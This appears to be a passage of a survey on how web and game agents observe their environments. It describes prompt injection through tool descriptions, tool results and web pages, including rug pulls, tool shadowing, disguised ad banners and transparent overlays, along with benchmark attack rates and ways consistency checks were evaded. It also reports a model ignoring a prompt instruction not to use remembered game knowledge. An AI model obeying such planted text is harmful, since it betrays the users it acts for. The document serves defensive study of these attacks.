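An API can give an agent the numbers behind a chart, without a screenshot. Stähle, Gyarmati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *VACP* on five interactive displays, including a map of flights and a scatterplot of athletes. Four models each attempted 15 tasks three times. With screenshots and the DOM, their success rates ranged from 28% to 73%. Agents that used only a simple set of tools for each display succeeded 89% of the time. The success rate was 97% with VACP, the researchers' own interface, which also describes the display's current state and available interactions.

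Adding screenshots and the DOM to VACP used more tokens and time without a matching rise in success. However, most of the tasks had exact answers, such as which country had the largest value in a given year, and such tasks favour direct access to data. Stähle and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can miss clusters and other dense patterns without the picture. An agent asked to find a mug that matches a photo of a shopper's kitchen would also need to see images.

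### The Model Context Protocol and WebMCP

Without a common format, a developer has to write a separate connection for every service an agent uses. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, provides such a format. A service runs an MCP server that lists its tools, and any compatible agent can read the list and call them. According to W3C (2025) minutes, Anthropic decided to move the protocol's development to the Agentic AI Foundation, under the Linux Foundation, partly because W3C's technical reviewers were concerned that MCP would not last.

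An MCP server usually runs separately from a website's pages, so its developer may have to recreate the user's login and basket on the server. WebMCP, a proposal from developers at Google, Microsoft and elsewhere, puts the tools in the page instead. According to *WebMCP*, an unofficial guide, the page's script registers each tool with the browser, and an agent asks the browser for the current list. When the agent calls a tool, the browser runs the page's code in the user's session, and the user can watch the page as it runs.

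WebMCP is not yet a standard. June records from W3C (2026) describe a plan to move it from a community group, where anyone can propose ideas, to a working group, which can develop standards. The minutes of W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) show that the architecture, privacy and security reviews were still unfinished on 20 August.

Companies have started using WebMCP anyway. *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting it into live products. On 5 November, the unofficial guide listed support in ChatGPT's desktop app and trials in Chrome and Edge, while the makers of Firefox and Safari were still discussing their positions. Chrome plans a trial through version 156 and estimates a full release in version 157 (*Intent to Experiment*). For now, an agent that visits arbitrary sites still needs to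 read pages.

### Two places for planted text

An API removes much of what misled agents on pages, such as banners that cover buttons, highlighted options and advertisements beside the price. A provider can still recreate some of these tricks. For example, if `buy_item` had an optional `gift_wrap` argument that defaulted to true and added $4, it would work like a pre-ticked box. An agent that sets `max_total` would be protected only if the fee took the order over the limit.

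Planted instructions can arrive in a tool's results or in its description. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP*, a Microsoft presentation (Huang, 2025), lists both routes. Results often contain text from strangers, such as reviews, emails or sellers' notes. The tool's provider writes the description, which can be harmful even if the agent never calls the tool, because the harness has already put it in the prompt.

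Attackers can use tool descriptions in several ways. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) credits the security company Invariant Labs with naming hidden instructions, rug pulls and tool shadowing. In a rug pull, the provider changes a tool after the user has approved it. In tool shadowing, one tool's description changes how the agent uses another. For example, a price-comparison tool's description could affect what the agent enters in the shop's `buy_item` tool.

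### Measured attack rates

AgentDojo, a 2024 test set, plants instructions in what tools return, such as the text of an email. Its three scores separate task success from attack success. Later tests also plant instructions in tool descriptions and use human attackers.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) reports tests of 45 attacks on 18 models in 12 agent frameworks. The attacks used tool descriptions, schema fields and results, and they succeeded in 22.9% of trials. In 64.9% of the successes, the evidence was that the agent called the attacker's tool. In another 23.0%, the agent contacted the attacker's server. In the remaining 12.1%, the server received a secret, so verified theft occurred in about 2.8% of all trials. None of the 12 frameworks had a deliberate defence against poisoned tools.

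The 22.9% figure combines descriptions and results, so it can't show which route is more dangerous. *Weighing the Envelope* summarises MCPTox, which tests descriptions alone, using 1,348 malicious cases based on 45 real MCP servers. More capable models were often easier to exploit, perhaps because they are better at following instructions.

That pattern doesn't hold everywhere. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models across tool use, coding and computer use. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, although both were strong models when they came out.

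Even a 0.5% success rate is dangerous if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 140 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but the participants found strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 target behaviours and on several model families.

*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October, found a higher average rate of successful attacks than the competition did. A language model judged 19.6% of attacked runs compromised, and a rule-based check counted 15.4%. No model explicitly refused in more than 1% of runs, so refusals can explain few of the failed attacks. The competition's lower rates don't show that its models were safer, since its attempts included everything participants tried, while a benchmark uses selected attacks.

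A designer's choice of model probably matters more than the choice of framework. *Weighing the Envelope* cites a comparison in which attack rates differed significantly between models but not between frameworks. It also cites an experiment in which the same prompt change reduced attacks on some models and increased them on others, so a defence needs testing on the model that will use it.

### A date field and a review field

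Suppose the shop's `get_product` tool returns two facts about the mug:

```json
{"delivery_date": "2026-12-11",
 "latest_review": "Nice colour, but the handle is small."}
```

Suppose a shopping API returns a delivery date supplied by the seller and a review written by a stranger. If the harness accepts only valid dates in the next 365 days, the date field has 365 possible values, none of which can contain an instruction to the agent. The seller can still give a false date, and an agent that must get a mug by Friday may choose that shop because of it.

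If a field has k possible values and the rest of the observation stays the same, whoever fills in the field can show the agent at most k different observations, and can only cause behavior that one of them would produce. A designer can test both values of a true-or-false field, but can't test every possible value of a 1,500-character review field, which could contain commands, invented complaints or text that imitates other fields.

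A schema limits what an API can pass to the model only if the harness enforces it. *WebMCP*, an early draft from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, defines a schema for what the agent sends to a tool but lets the tool return any value. A tool that requires a precisely specified delivery date as input can therefore still return a paragraph of text. The harness should reject a returned `delivery_date` that isn't a date and leave the rejected text out of the error message, because otherwise the text will still reach the model.

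Structured fields can replace some free text. A star rating from 1 to 5 may be enough to choose between two mugs, and a fixed list of complaints, such as "broken" or "late", may cover most of what the rating leaves out. But if the user asks what buyers think of the handle, the agent needs the reviews themselves. The designer then has to keep the reviews away from the part of the agent that plans and acts, through the way the agent combines its inputs.

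Strict interfaces can also block useful work. In *The Agent in the Middle*, Yang and Hu (2026) studied a different threat, a malicious user who tries to exploit a website's flaws through an agent. They built several interfaces to 12 applications, including one that accepted questions in ordinary language but passed on only values that fitted typed slots. Depending on the interface, 39% to 95% of 44 known flaws remained exploitable. Changing the agent changed this share by at most 4.5 percentage points. Some of the restrictive interfaces also lost legitimate functions. The experiment did not include planted text, but a designer who removes free-text fields risks a similar loss.

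### Setting up the tools

Google Chrome Labs' *WebMCP* demonstration advertises using tools as more secure than reading pages, but Google's security advice is more cautious. Chrome for Developers (2026) warns that no one can guarantee safety inside a language model and asks sites to label as untrusted any tool that returns text written by users. It also recommends limits of 500 characters for a tool's description and 1,500 for its output. A harmful instruction can fit within either limit, so the limits mainly keep tools concise.

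The site sets the labels itself, so they help when an honest shop displays strangers' reviews but not when the shop itself is dishonest. A dishonest site could mark a tool that places orders as read-only. The harness should therefore treat every result as untrusted and use its own list to decide which tools need the user's confirmation.

Before relying on an API, the designer should try a sample of real tasks and record which ones the agent can't complete with it. Song and colleagues found that half of 100 sampled tasks were impossible through the API alone. If the agent falls back on the page for those tasks, it can be exposed to the page's deceptions again. Adding a missing operation to the API may therefore be safer and faster than using the page.

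The harness should load only the tools that a task needs, which saves tokens and keeps other providers' descriptions out of the prompt. It can also store a copy of each approved description and trigger a new review if the text changes. This check would expose a rug pull that alters the description, but not one that changes only what the tool does.

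## Combining inputs and checking them against one another

An agent can receive the accessibility tree, a screenshot and API replies together. This might make it safer, because one input can reveal a lie in another. If a dishonest shop names its Close button "Buy" in the tree, an agent that also has the screenshot can read "Close" on the button. But adding an input could also make the agent less safe. If a designer adds the tree to help a screenshot-only agent click accurately, the agent's input now includes any command planted off screen, which could not reach it before.

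Which of these happens depends on how the agent uses the two inputs. Suppose a deception in the tree would mislead the agent in 30% of tasks, and one in the screenshot in 20%. An agent that acts on either input alone will be misled in 30% to 50% of tasks, depending on how often both deceptions work in the same task. An agent that acts only when the inputs agree will be misled in at most 20%, but it will also stop needlessly more often. If each input shows the right control in 95% of tasks, both may show it in as few as 90%.

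A harness that simply puts both inputs in the prompt enforces neither rule and leaves the model to detect and handle any conflict.

### The same agent with and without screenshots

Wu and colleagues tested the web agent Browser Use in a text setting and a vision setting. *Atomicity for Agents* describes Browser Use as pairing page structure with a screenshot, so the vision setting probably adds screenshots to the text. The tests covered six harness configurations, seven models and 505 attack tasks. In 158 tasks the page contained a prompt injection, in 187 it had a deceptive design, and in 160 the user asked for something harmful. The first three columns of figures show attack success rates, and the last shows the share of all attacks that the agent resisted. All four columns exclude tasks that the agent could not operate.

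| Harness | Prompt injection | Deceptive design | Harmful request | Resisted overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E, text | 25.2% | 23.0% | 8.5% | 79.8% |
| Skyvern 1.0, vision | 8.0% | 24.0% | 32.8% | 78.2% |
| Browser Use, text | 35.4% | 37.1% | 25.9% | 66.2% |
| Browser Use, vision | 40.6% | 36.2% | 21.2% | 65.9% |
| Skyvern 2.0, vision | 39.8% | 42.8% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| SeeAct, vision | 49.4% | 54.4% | 25.0% | 57.7% |

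Browser Use resisted almost the same share of attacks with vision as without it, partly because two differences offset each other. With vision, prompt injection succeeded 5 percentage points more often and harmful requests 5 points less often. The effect also varied by model, as vision raised GPT-4o's overall resistance by 3.6 points and lowered GPT-5.1's by 5.1. Adding screenshots also had mixed effects in the Android tests described earlier. So neither expectation holds in general, at least when the harness doesn't compare the inputs.

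The rest of the harness mattered much more. Both versions of Skyvern use vision, yet prompt injection succeeded in 8% of tasks with one version and 40% with the other. When both ran on GPT-4o, Agent-E resisted 84% of attacks and Skyvern 2.0 resisted only 43%.

Agent-E filters pages most heavily, passing on only the text and elements that seem relevant to the task. To test this filter, Wu and colleagues let every page element through and ran 100 attack tasks with GPT-4o. The share of attacks stopped at this stage fell from 56.9% to 50.7%. Those percentages match 41 of 72 usable tasks and 36 of 71, and a difference of five tasks could easily be chance. The paper's wider breakdown by stage is also doubtful, because it lists Agent-E's filter as stopping 79% of attacks from web pages, while the whole agent stopped only 75% to 77%.

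Changing the planning made a bigger difference. Agent-E uses one model to write a plan and another to carry it out, and the logs show planted instructions passing from the first to the second. Once the first model had made "download the required file" a step in the plan, the second treated it as a legitimate order. When the researchers also gave the second model the user's original request, the share of remaining attacks stopped at the planning stage rose from 19% to 44%, though only a few dozen tasks reached that stage.

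Skyvern 2.0 was the most capable harness and could perform 85% of the tasks, compared with 61% for Agent-E, but only SeeAct resisted fewer attacks. An agent that is good at completing forms will also complete the harmful parts unless something stops it. Six configurations are too few to show that competence generally lowers security, and these six also differ in many other ways.

Some of the attack pages contained no planted instructions or persuasive text. One had a credit-card field in a form for choosing courses, and agents filled it in. With SeeAct, pages like this succeeded about as often as those with a planted instruction (50% against 49%). The tree and the screenshot would both show the field with the same label, so comparing them would not reveal the attack. The agent has to compare the field with what the user asked for.

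### Checking the tree against the screenshot

A consistency check compares what two channels convey about the same thing and stops the agent if they conflict. Comparing whole pages would produce constant false alarms, because even legitimate pages, such as the checkout page, differ between channels. Checking only the control that the agent is about to use is more practical.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind. One model looks at the screenshot and gives the position of a control, such as the button that accepts cookies. A second model receives the page structure, the proposed position and the original instruction. If the element at that position appears to be something else in disguise, such as an advertisement or a transparent overlay, the harness stops the task.

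The researchers attacked this check with an advertising banner that looked like a cookie notice and linked to the attacker's site. In an ordinary image advertisement, the advertiser supplies only a picture and a link, and the page structure labels the frame around them "Advertisement". The check flagged 6 of 10 attacks that used image advertisements. In advertisements that let the advertiser supply HTML, the page structure described a cookie notice, as the picture did, and the attack got past the check.

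The difference is that the advertising network wrote the label "Advertisement", so the attacker couldn't change it, whereas with HTML the attacker wrote both versions and could make them agree. A site's owner usually controls both the tree and the screenshot, so comparing them offers little protection against a dishonest shop.

The researchers then added another vision model to compare the first model's answer with the screenshot. It flagged 5 of 10 HTML advertisements. They also altered a banner's pixels so that the first model clicked on a particular drug instead of a database of natural products, and said it did so because the drug was a natural product. The drug's link was genuine and the explanation sounded reasonable, so neither check stopped the click. The researchers computed the altered banner for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model.

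The page-structure check wrongly stopped 4 of 17 harmless tasks over up to five attempts at each. In three of them, it mistook a real cookie notice for a fake. If one task in 100 involved an image advertisement of this kind, a check with these rates would stop about 39 harmless tasks for every attack it caught. The samples are tiny, but false alarms would have to be far rarer for most users to tolerate them. Even a near-perfect detection score can mislead. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) found that a detector of malicious banners may have been reacting to any banner with text.

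A narrower search can help. Some of the image advertisements failed because the agent searched the page structure specifically for a button, which an advertiser who supplies only a picture can't create.

### Separating untrusted text from planning

A consistency check works only if a model detects the deception. Separation limits the damage even when no model detects it, because the model that decides what to do does not receive text that outsiders can write.

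In Foerster and colleagues' system, a planner receives the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program before the agent looks at the screen. For the mug, the program might find the total, stop if it is over $18, and otherwise find the Buy button and click it. A separate vision model supplies the total and the button's position as the program runs. Its output never reaches the planner, so a review containing an instruction to buy ten mugs can't add a step to the plan.

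The planner has to anticipate everything the agent might encounter on the screen, including cookie notices, covered buttons and clicks that do nothing. The plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and on a typical run about half the steps were fallbacks the agent never used.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* describes Prudentia, a more flexible system from Microsoft. Its planner receives the accessibility tree with placeholders in place of posts and other text written by users. It can open a placeholder if it needs the contents. The harness labels all data as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything derived from both is untrusted:

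T ⊔ U = U

where ⊔ is the rule for combining labels. Once the planner has opened an untrusted text, its later decisions count as untrusted too. The harness then asks the user before any consequential action, unless the user vouched for the text when the planner opened it.

The table compares task success with and without separation. The figures for OSWorld leave out 30 tasks that OSWorld's software can't score. The WASP figures are for OpenAI's o4-mini on pages that contained attacks.

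| Test | Without separation | With separation |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, UI-TARS, one attempt | 60 of 339 | 51 of 339 |
| OSWorld, UI-TARS, best of three attempts | Not tested | 77 of 339 |
| Tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, one attempt | 109 of 109 | 31 of 109 |
| Tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, best of five attempts | Not tested | 62 of 109 |
| WASP, code-hosting site | 64.6% | 72.9% |
| WASP, forum | 36.1% | 63.9% |

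Foerster and colleagues report that separation improved the results of small models by up to 19%, but that figure compares three attempts with separation to one attempt without it. On a single attempt, UI-TARS did slightly worse with separation. Given five attempts, the separated system using Claude solved 57% of the 109 tasks that Claude had solved without separation. Given one attempt, it solved 28%. These percentages somewhat overstate the loss, because Claude might not have solved all 109 tasks a second time even without separation.

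Extra attempts are useful only if there is a way to identify which one succeeded and the failed ones do no harm. An agent that tries five times to buy a mug could end up with five mugs. The system also used 1.9 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 6.6 times as many with both consistency checks. A version that consulted the planner again at every step used almost 30 times as many.

Better planners should reduce the loss. In a test of nine planners from 2025 on 17 tasks, GPT-5's plans solved 12 within five attempts, while the weakest planner's solved 4.

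Prudentia did not lose any task performance on WASP because the users' tasks were to upvote or comment on a post, which the agent could do without reading what other people had written. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site, but never diverted Prudentia. The ordinary agent completed fewer tasks partly because the planted instructions distracted it.

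Separation reduces task completion more when the task depends on untrusted text, such as "do what this email asks". On AgentDojo, earlier separation systems reduced task completion by up to 30%. That comparison is a little unfair, because the unprotected agents could act without approval, while many real products ask the user to approve each consequential action. When neither agent could ask for approval, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks with OpenAI's o3-mini, and an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3%.

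People who receive many approval requests tend to stop reading them. If an email lists ten tasks, Prudentia can ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the user then has to check the whole email, including any text that the agent receives but the screen doesn't show.

Separation doesn't stop an outsider from supplying false information. The fake cookie notice worked on a separated agent because closing cookie notices was already part of the plan. Stealing money would be harder, because the user's plan would have to include a payment and the attacker would have to cause at least two wrong answers that fit together, such as a false recipient and the matching confirmation button. Prudentia's tests treated the site's own buttons and labels as trusted, so they don't show protection against a dishonest site owner.

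### When the page changes before the agent acts

All these defences can fail if the page changes while the model is thinking. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time between screenshot and action on ten OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. The delay averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

*Atomicity for Agents* defines the problem through an action's binding, the element or value that the action refers to in a given state. If the agent observes state s and acts in state s′, the action goes wrong when

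s ≠ s′ and Bind(a, s) ≠ Bind(a, s′)

For example, a click at a fixed position may refer to Buy in s and to an advertisement in s′.

The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages built for the study and five cases on live websites. Three agents acted on page elements and seven clicked by coordinates. The table shows the total failures for each group across all its agents and cases.

| What changed | Example | Acting on elements | Clicking coordinates |
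|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link | 0 of 15 | 35 of 35 |
| Values | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 | 21 of 21 | 49 of 49 |
| Time limit | A login code expires | 6 of 6 | 14 of 14 |

If an element moves, an action bound to it still reaches it, and if the element disappears, the action usually fails without hitting anything else. Binding doesn't help when the element stays in place but its meaning changes, as with the ticket price.

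How an agent acted mattered more here than what it read. Midscene, one of the ten, receives page structure but clicks by coordinates, and it failed every case. Some cases are harsh, though. Two counted a failure if a live share or Bitcoin price changed before the agent reported it, which will sometimes happen to any agent that needs several seconds to answer.

The harness should capture the screenshot and the tree as close together in time as possible. If it reads the tree a second after taking the screenshot, a rotating advertisement can make the two disagree on a page that contains no deception.

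### Checking again just before acting

The obvious remedy is to check the page again before acting. *Atomicity for Agents* does this with a monitor that runs in the page while the model plans. The monitor records added or removed elements, changes to text and to attributes such as link addresses, and changes in element size. If it has recorded any changes by the time the agent is ready to act, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

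The researchers added the monitor to OpenAI's sample agent, which had failed all 14 cases. With the monitor, the agent never acted wrongly in ten runs of each case. The monitor added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A warning in the prompt about changing pages made no difference.

Since every case involved a change to the page, cancelling after any change was likely to work. The experiment did not measure how often the monitor would interrupt ordinary tasks. According to the paper, advertisements and other moving parts can trigger it. If a page replaces an advertisement every five seconds and the agent needs ten seconds to plan, the agent may never be able to click. Cancelling also doesn't help an agent that is too slow to enter a login code before it expires.

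About 0.13 seconds remained between the final check and the action. Suppose planning takes between 10 and 15 seconds, with every duration equally likely. An attacker who schedules one change can then hit a gap of length w with a probability of at most

w / (15 − 10) = 0.13 / 5 = 2.6%

In practice the attacks succeeded less often than that, in 2 of 1,000 trials when the change came at a fixed time and in 3 of 1,000 when the time was random.

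A second observation can catch a change only if it covers the channel in which the change happens. Xu tested a check for desktop agents that compares the area around the planned click, the rest of the screen and the list of open windows with their earlier state. The attacker was a program already running on the user's computer. The check stopped all 180 attacks that put a new window or overlay on the screen, and it raised no alarms in 30 harmless trials. Then the attacker placed a transparent element over a web page's order button. The screen looked the same, so the check stopped only 1 of 45 attacks, and it caught that one because of an unrelated flicker in the browser.

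The attack switched on a transparent element that was already in the page, so a monitor inside the page could catch it if it watches for style changes. But the monitor would miss a desktop window that opened over the browser. An agent that plans from screenshots may therefore need the page structure for its final check, even if it doesn't need it for anything else.

Neither check can detect a price that has changed only on the shop's server. To catch that, the action has to include the condition, as `buy_item` does with its `max_total` argument. *Atomicity for Agents* proposes something similar for browsers, which don't offer it yet. The agent would submit a click together with the conditions it relied on, such as the button's identity and position, and the browser would carry out the click only if those conditions still held.

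Until they do, a harness could recheck only the facts that the next action depends on. Before buying the mug, it would confirm that the displayed total is still at most $18 and that the Buy button is still the topmost element where the click will land. A change to an advertisement elsewhere on the page would then not interrupt the purchase. None of these studies tested such a narrow check, so the designer would have to measure how often it misses harmful changes and how often it stops harmless tasks.

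## Choosing inputs for game-playing agents

A game's true state is stored in the program's memory, so a designer can check exactly which inputs distinguish the states that need different actions. The designer can also change only the input, for example by giving one agent a level as pixels and another agent the same level as numbers.

In Pong, for example, a single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so two states that need opposite moves can look the same. An agent can tell them apart from two consecutive frames, or from the game's memory, where the program has to store the ball's direction.

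A designer can score an agent from the game's memory without letting the agent read that memory. *PokeGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a 3D Pokémon game, reads the player's coordinates and task variables from the emulator's memory to judge success, but does not give the agent the raw values. This is a sensible default, since a score computed from the agent's view could not reflect anything missing from that view.

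### Pixels, memory and object lists in Atari

The Atari 2600 console has 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory to hold every position, timer and health value. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which made Atari games a standard test for learning agents, compared inputs computed from the screen with inputs taken from this memory. The memory version gave the agent each bit, plus an input for each of the 523,776 pairs of bits that was on only when both bits were. The simple learning method needed these pair inputs to use combinations such as "the door is open and the player has the key". Some cartridges had extra memory that the researchers left out, so in those games the 1,024 bits may not be the full state.

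Raw memory is also hard to interpret. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2023) report in *OCAtari* that one byte can combine an object's type, orientation and offset. They decoded the bytes by correlating each one with what appeared on screen, and by changing bytes to see what moved. Their software turns the memory into a list of objects, each with a type, position, size and colour.

They compared this list with the output of two neural networks that find objects in the pixels. The table gives F1 scores, with a hand-built colour detector as the reference:

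| Game | SPACE, from pixels | SPOC, from pixels | Object list from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 3.6 | 40.2 | 99.3 |
| Pong | 10.7 | 87.4 | 94.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.4 | 90.5 | 87.4 |
| Average of seven games | 31.5 | 77.3 | 93.9 |

The lower score in Ms. Pac-Man is partly misleading. Ghosts blink and overlap, so the screen doesn't always show them all. The memory list still includes the hidden ghosts, which counts as an error. An agent using this list has slightly more information than a player does when a ghost is hidden.

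Delfosse and colleagues trained agents on eight games, giving them only the positions of moving objects in the last two frames. These agents used a small network with no tuning and did at least as well as agents trained on pixels. Earlier, Sygnowski and Michalewski (2016) trained networks on raw memory in Bowling, Breakout and Seaquest. Their results were comparable to those from pixels, and better in Seaquest. Giving a network both memory and pixels did not improve results.

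An object list can still omit something important. OCAtari treats walls as background, which does no harm in Pong but leaves out the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. But a list makes it easy to remove a misleading cue. In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can learn to watch that paddle instead of the ball, much as the driving policy learned to watch the brake light. The designer can delete the computer's paddle from the list and see whether the agent still plays well.

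### AlphaStar and a fair view of the map

If the aim is for an agent to win, there is no reason to limit it to what a human player sees. However, extra information can spoil a comparison between the agent and people.

In the strategy game StarCraft II, a person sees a small part of the map at a time and has to move the camera to see the rest. In the matches DeepMind announced in January 2019, its agent AlphaStar received the properties of all its own units and every visible enemy unit on the whole map at once. It beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, 5–0 each. A new version that had to move a camera then lost a live game to MaNa.

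DeepMind argued that the original AlphaStar agents had gained little from their wider view. It said they had shifted their attention about 30 times a minute, about as often as a professional player, and that the camera version was almost as strong in internal tests. One loss by a camera agent with only a week's training is weak evidence against DeepMind's argument. Critics replied that a player who never has to move the camera can control several battles at once, and that AlphaStar also acted in short bursts too fast and precise for a person.

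Later in 2019, DeepMind published a version of AlphaStar with a camera view and stricter limits on its rate of action, agreed with the professional player TLO. This version ranked above 99.8% of active players. It still received lists of units, so it never had to recognise a unit from its picture. A fair comparison with human players has to specify what the agent observes and how quickly and accurately it can act. Giving the agent a similar camera view makes only part of what it observes comparable.

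### BALROG's comparison of text and images

For language models, the usual choice is between a picture and a written description. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *BALROG*, tested both on a set of games that runs from simple grid worlds to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. A typical description, from Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, is "You see a key 1 step to the right and 2 steps forward". Some runs added a picture of the current state, while the record of earlier states stayed in text. These are the average scores for progress through the games:

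| Model | Text | Text and image | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.6% | 35.5% | +2.8 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3% | 22.6% | −9.8 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 27.3% | 21.0% | −6.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 21.0% | 25.8% | +4.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.4% | 15.4% | −2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16.8% | 8.4% | −8.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.6% | 14.9% | +0.3 |

GPT-4o did worse with the picture, and the drop is far too large to be chance. By Blackwell's theorem, an ideal agent can't do worse with an extra input, so the drop came from how GPT-4o used the picture. Claude did better with the picture, but its gain is within sampling error.

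Gemini 1.5 Pro's gain is probably not real either. The second column presumably covers only five of the six games, because TextWorld has no pictures. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored zero on TextWorld because Google's interface flagged the harmless prompts as unsafe. If each game counts equally, its text score on the other five was 25.2%, and adding pictures raised it by about half a point.

These models are long out of date. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, July 2026) quotes leaderboard scores for Gemini 3 Pro of 57.3% on Crafter, a survival game; 40.0% on MiniHack, a set of short dungeon tasks; and 6.8% on NetHack. The best NetHack score in the original paper was about 1.6%. The quoted scores don't compare text with images, and they are a poor guide to current models because they leave out the newest ones.

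Wu, Zhu and colleagues also improved an older open model, Qwen2.5-32B, by changing only how it kept notes. With a window of its 16 latest observations, it scored 19.6% on Crafter and 2.5% on MiniHack. The researchers then gave it files to write in and had a stronger model review full games and revise the system. In NetHack, for instance, the reviewer found a map file containing thousands of duplicate coordinates. After these revisions and some training of a separate copy that handled the notes, it scored 51.4% and 30.0%. Qwen2.5-72B, which is more than twice as large, scored 27.3% and 5.0% without the notes. A designer whose agent keeps getting lost may therefore gain more from improving its record of past observations than from adding detail to the current one.

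Text can keep all the detail of an image. In *PRO-LONG* (2026), agents without vision received puzzle boards as grids of 64 × 64 characters, one for each pixel, with a different symbol for each of 16 colours. The grid and the picture contain the same information, so any difference in results would come from how well the model reads each one.

### Memory data in the Pokémon runs

In March 2025, the independent developer Joel Zhang began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue. According to Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model struggled to use the raw pixels of the Game Boy screen, so the harness translated parts of the game's memory into text. The harness also kept a map of the tiles the agent had explored, with each tile's type and how often the agent had visited it. The map showed nothing about unexplored areas, but it gave the agent a perfect record of explored ones,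 which human players don't have.

For part of the game, Zhang removed the images and the agent did roughly as well, so the text must have contained nearly everything the agent could use. The first run took 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. The second took 406.5 hours with a fixed harness, but it also used a newer version of the model and a different prompt, so the harness may not explain the difference.

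An agent described as reading the game's memory may receive only part of the game's state. According to Nous Research's guide for its Pokémon agent, the memory data includes position and health but not what is around the player. The guide instructs the agent to take a screenshot every two to four steps.

Claude's public attempt at Pokémon Red used screenshots with some added text and markings. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* describes how Claude Opus 4.5 spent weeks in one building because it ignored a key card on the floor, even though the harness had marked the card with a small label. Opus 4.5 later failed to see the floor switches in a cave near the end of the game, and Opus 4.6 spent months stuck in the same cave. Opus 4.7 saw the switches and finished in May 2026.

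The harness had changed too. Opus 4.7 could enlarge part of the screen and store screenshots for reference, though it recognised the switches without enlarging them. It could also press more buttons per step, which makes its step count hard to compare. One viewer who had followed the runs argued that Opus 4.6 noticed the odd tile but dismissed it as decoration, in which case a sharper picture alone would not have been enough.

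### Playing from the screen alone

OpenCV reports that in 2025, the best model on VideoGameBench, a test that supplies only the screen, completed 0.48% of the games in real time. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or data from the game's memory.

Anthropic did not publish the harness. The blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a similar one, which gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn and its own notes. The model won the first of the game's eight badges after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. The blogger stopped the run at 2,000 turns, so the replication supports only the beginning of Anthropic's result.

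The logs also showed the model using information it hadn't observed in the game. It predicted which Pokémon its rival would choose and wrote down an errand 141 turns before the game assigned it, despite an instruction in the prompt not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. Walkthroughs in a model's training data can supply facts that are missing from the observation, but they can also mislead the model. Gemini, for example, spent many hours looking for a tea that exists only in the remakes of the game it was playing.

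Testing an agent on an unfamiliar game makes it easier to tell how much of its performance comes from perceiving the screen and how much from prior knowledge of the game. *GameBoyWorlds* gives agents unprocessed screen frames and includes obscure fan-made games that probably appear little in models' training data.

Training on games can make screen input practical for small models. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* that Lumine 2 finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* from pixels alone in 23.7 hours; the average player takes about 27. The agent was built on a model with 9 billion parameters and trained on more than 10,000 hours of play.

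An agent can also get help from its list of actions. Downing (2026) reports in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* that the system finished the game in under a week by picking from a list of choices, with Claude Opus 5 coaching it past dead ends. If the choices include "enter the cave", the agent learns that there is a cave. Anyone comparing game agents should therefore record what the action list reveals, along with the text, maps and markings that the harness adds.

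### Altered pixels and hostile opponents

Early attacks on game agents changed the pixels. Sandy Huang and colleagues (2017) used the weights of networks trained on four Atari games to calculate small changes to the screen image. In many cases, shifting each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by at least half. That shift is about a quarter of one level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, too small for an ordinary screenshot to store. An attacker would have to change the pixel values inside the agent's software, which few opponents could do.

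An opponent can always try to mislead an agent through legal moves, which are visible whether the agent observes pixels, memory or an object list. Many online games also let players choose a name or send messages. If a harness copies these into a language model's prompt, an opponent can use them to plant instructions. Replacing each name with a label such as "Player 2" prevents this for names, but moves can't be replaced because the agent needs to see them.

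In the robot contests described earlier, hiding the blocker from the runner made the runner do better against the adversary but worse against a normal opponent. Gleave and colleagues point out that these players therefore have no fixed order of strength.

Whether to hide the opponent depends on how many opponents are adversarial. If that share is p and there are no draws, the win rates given earlier imply these chances of winning for the runner:

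sighted: 0.53(1 − p) + 0.14p

blind: 0.22(1 − p) + 0.99p

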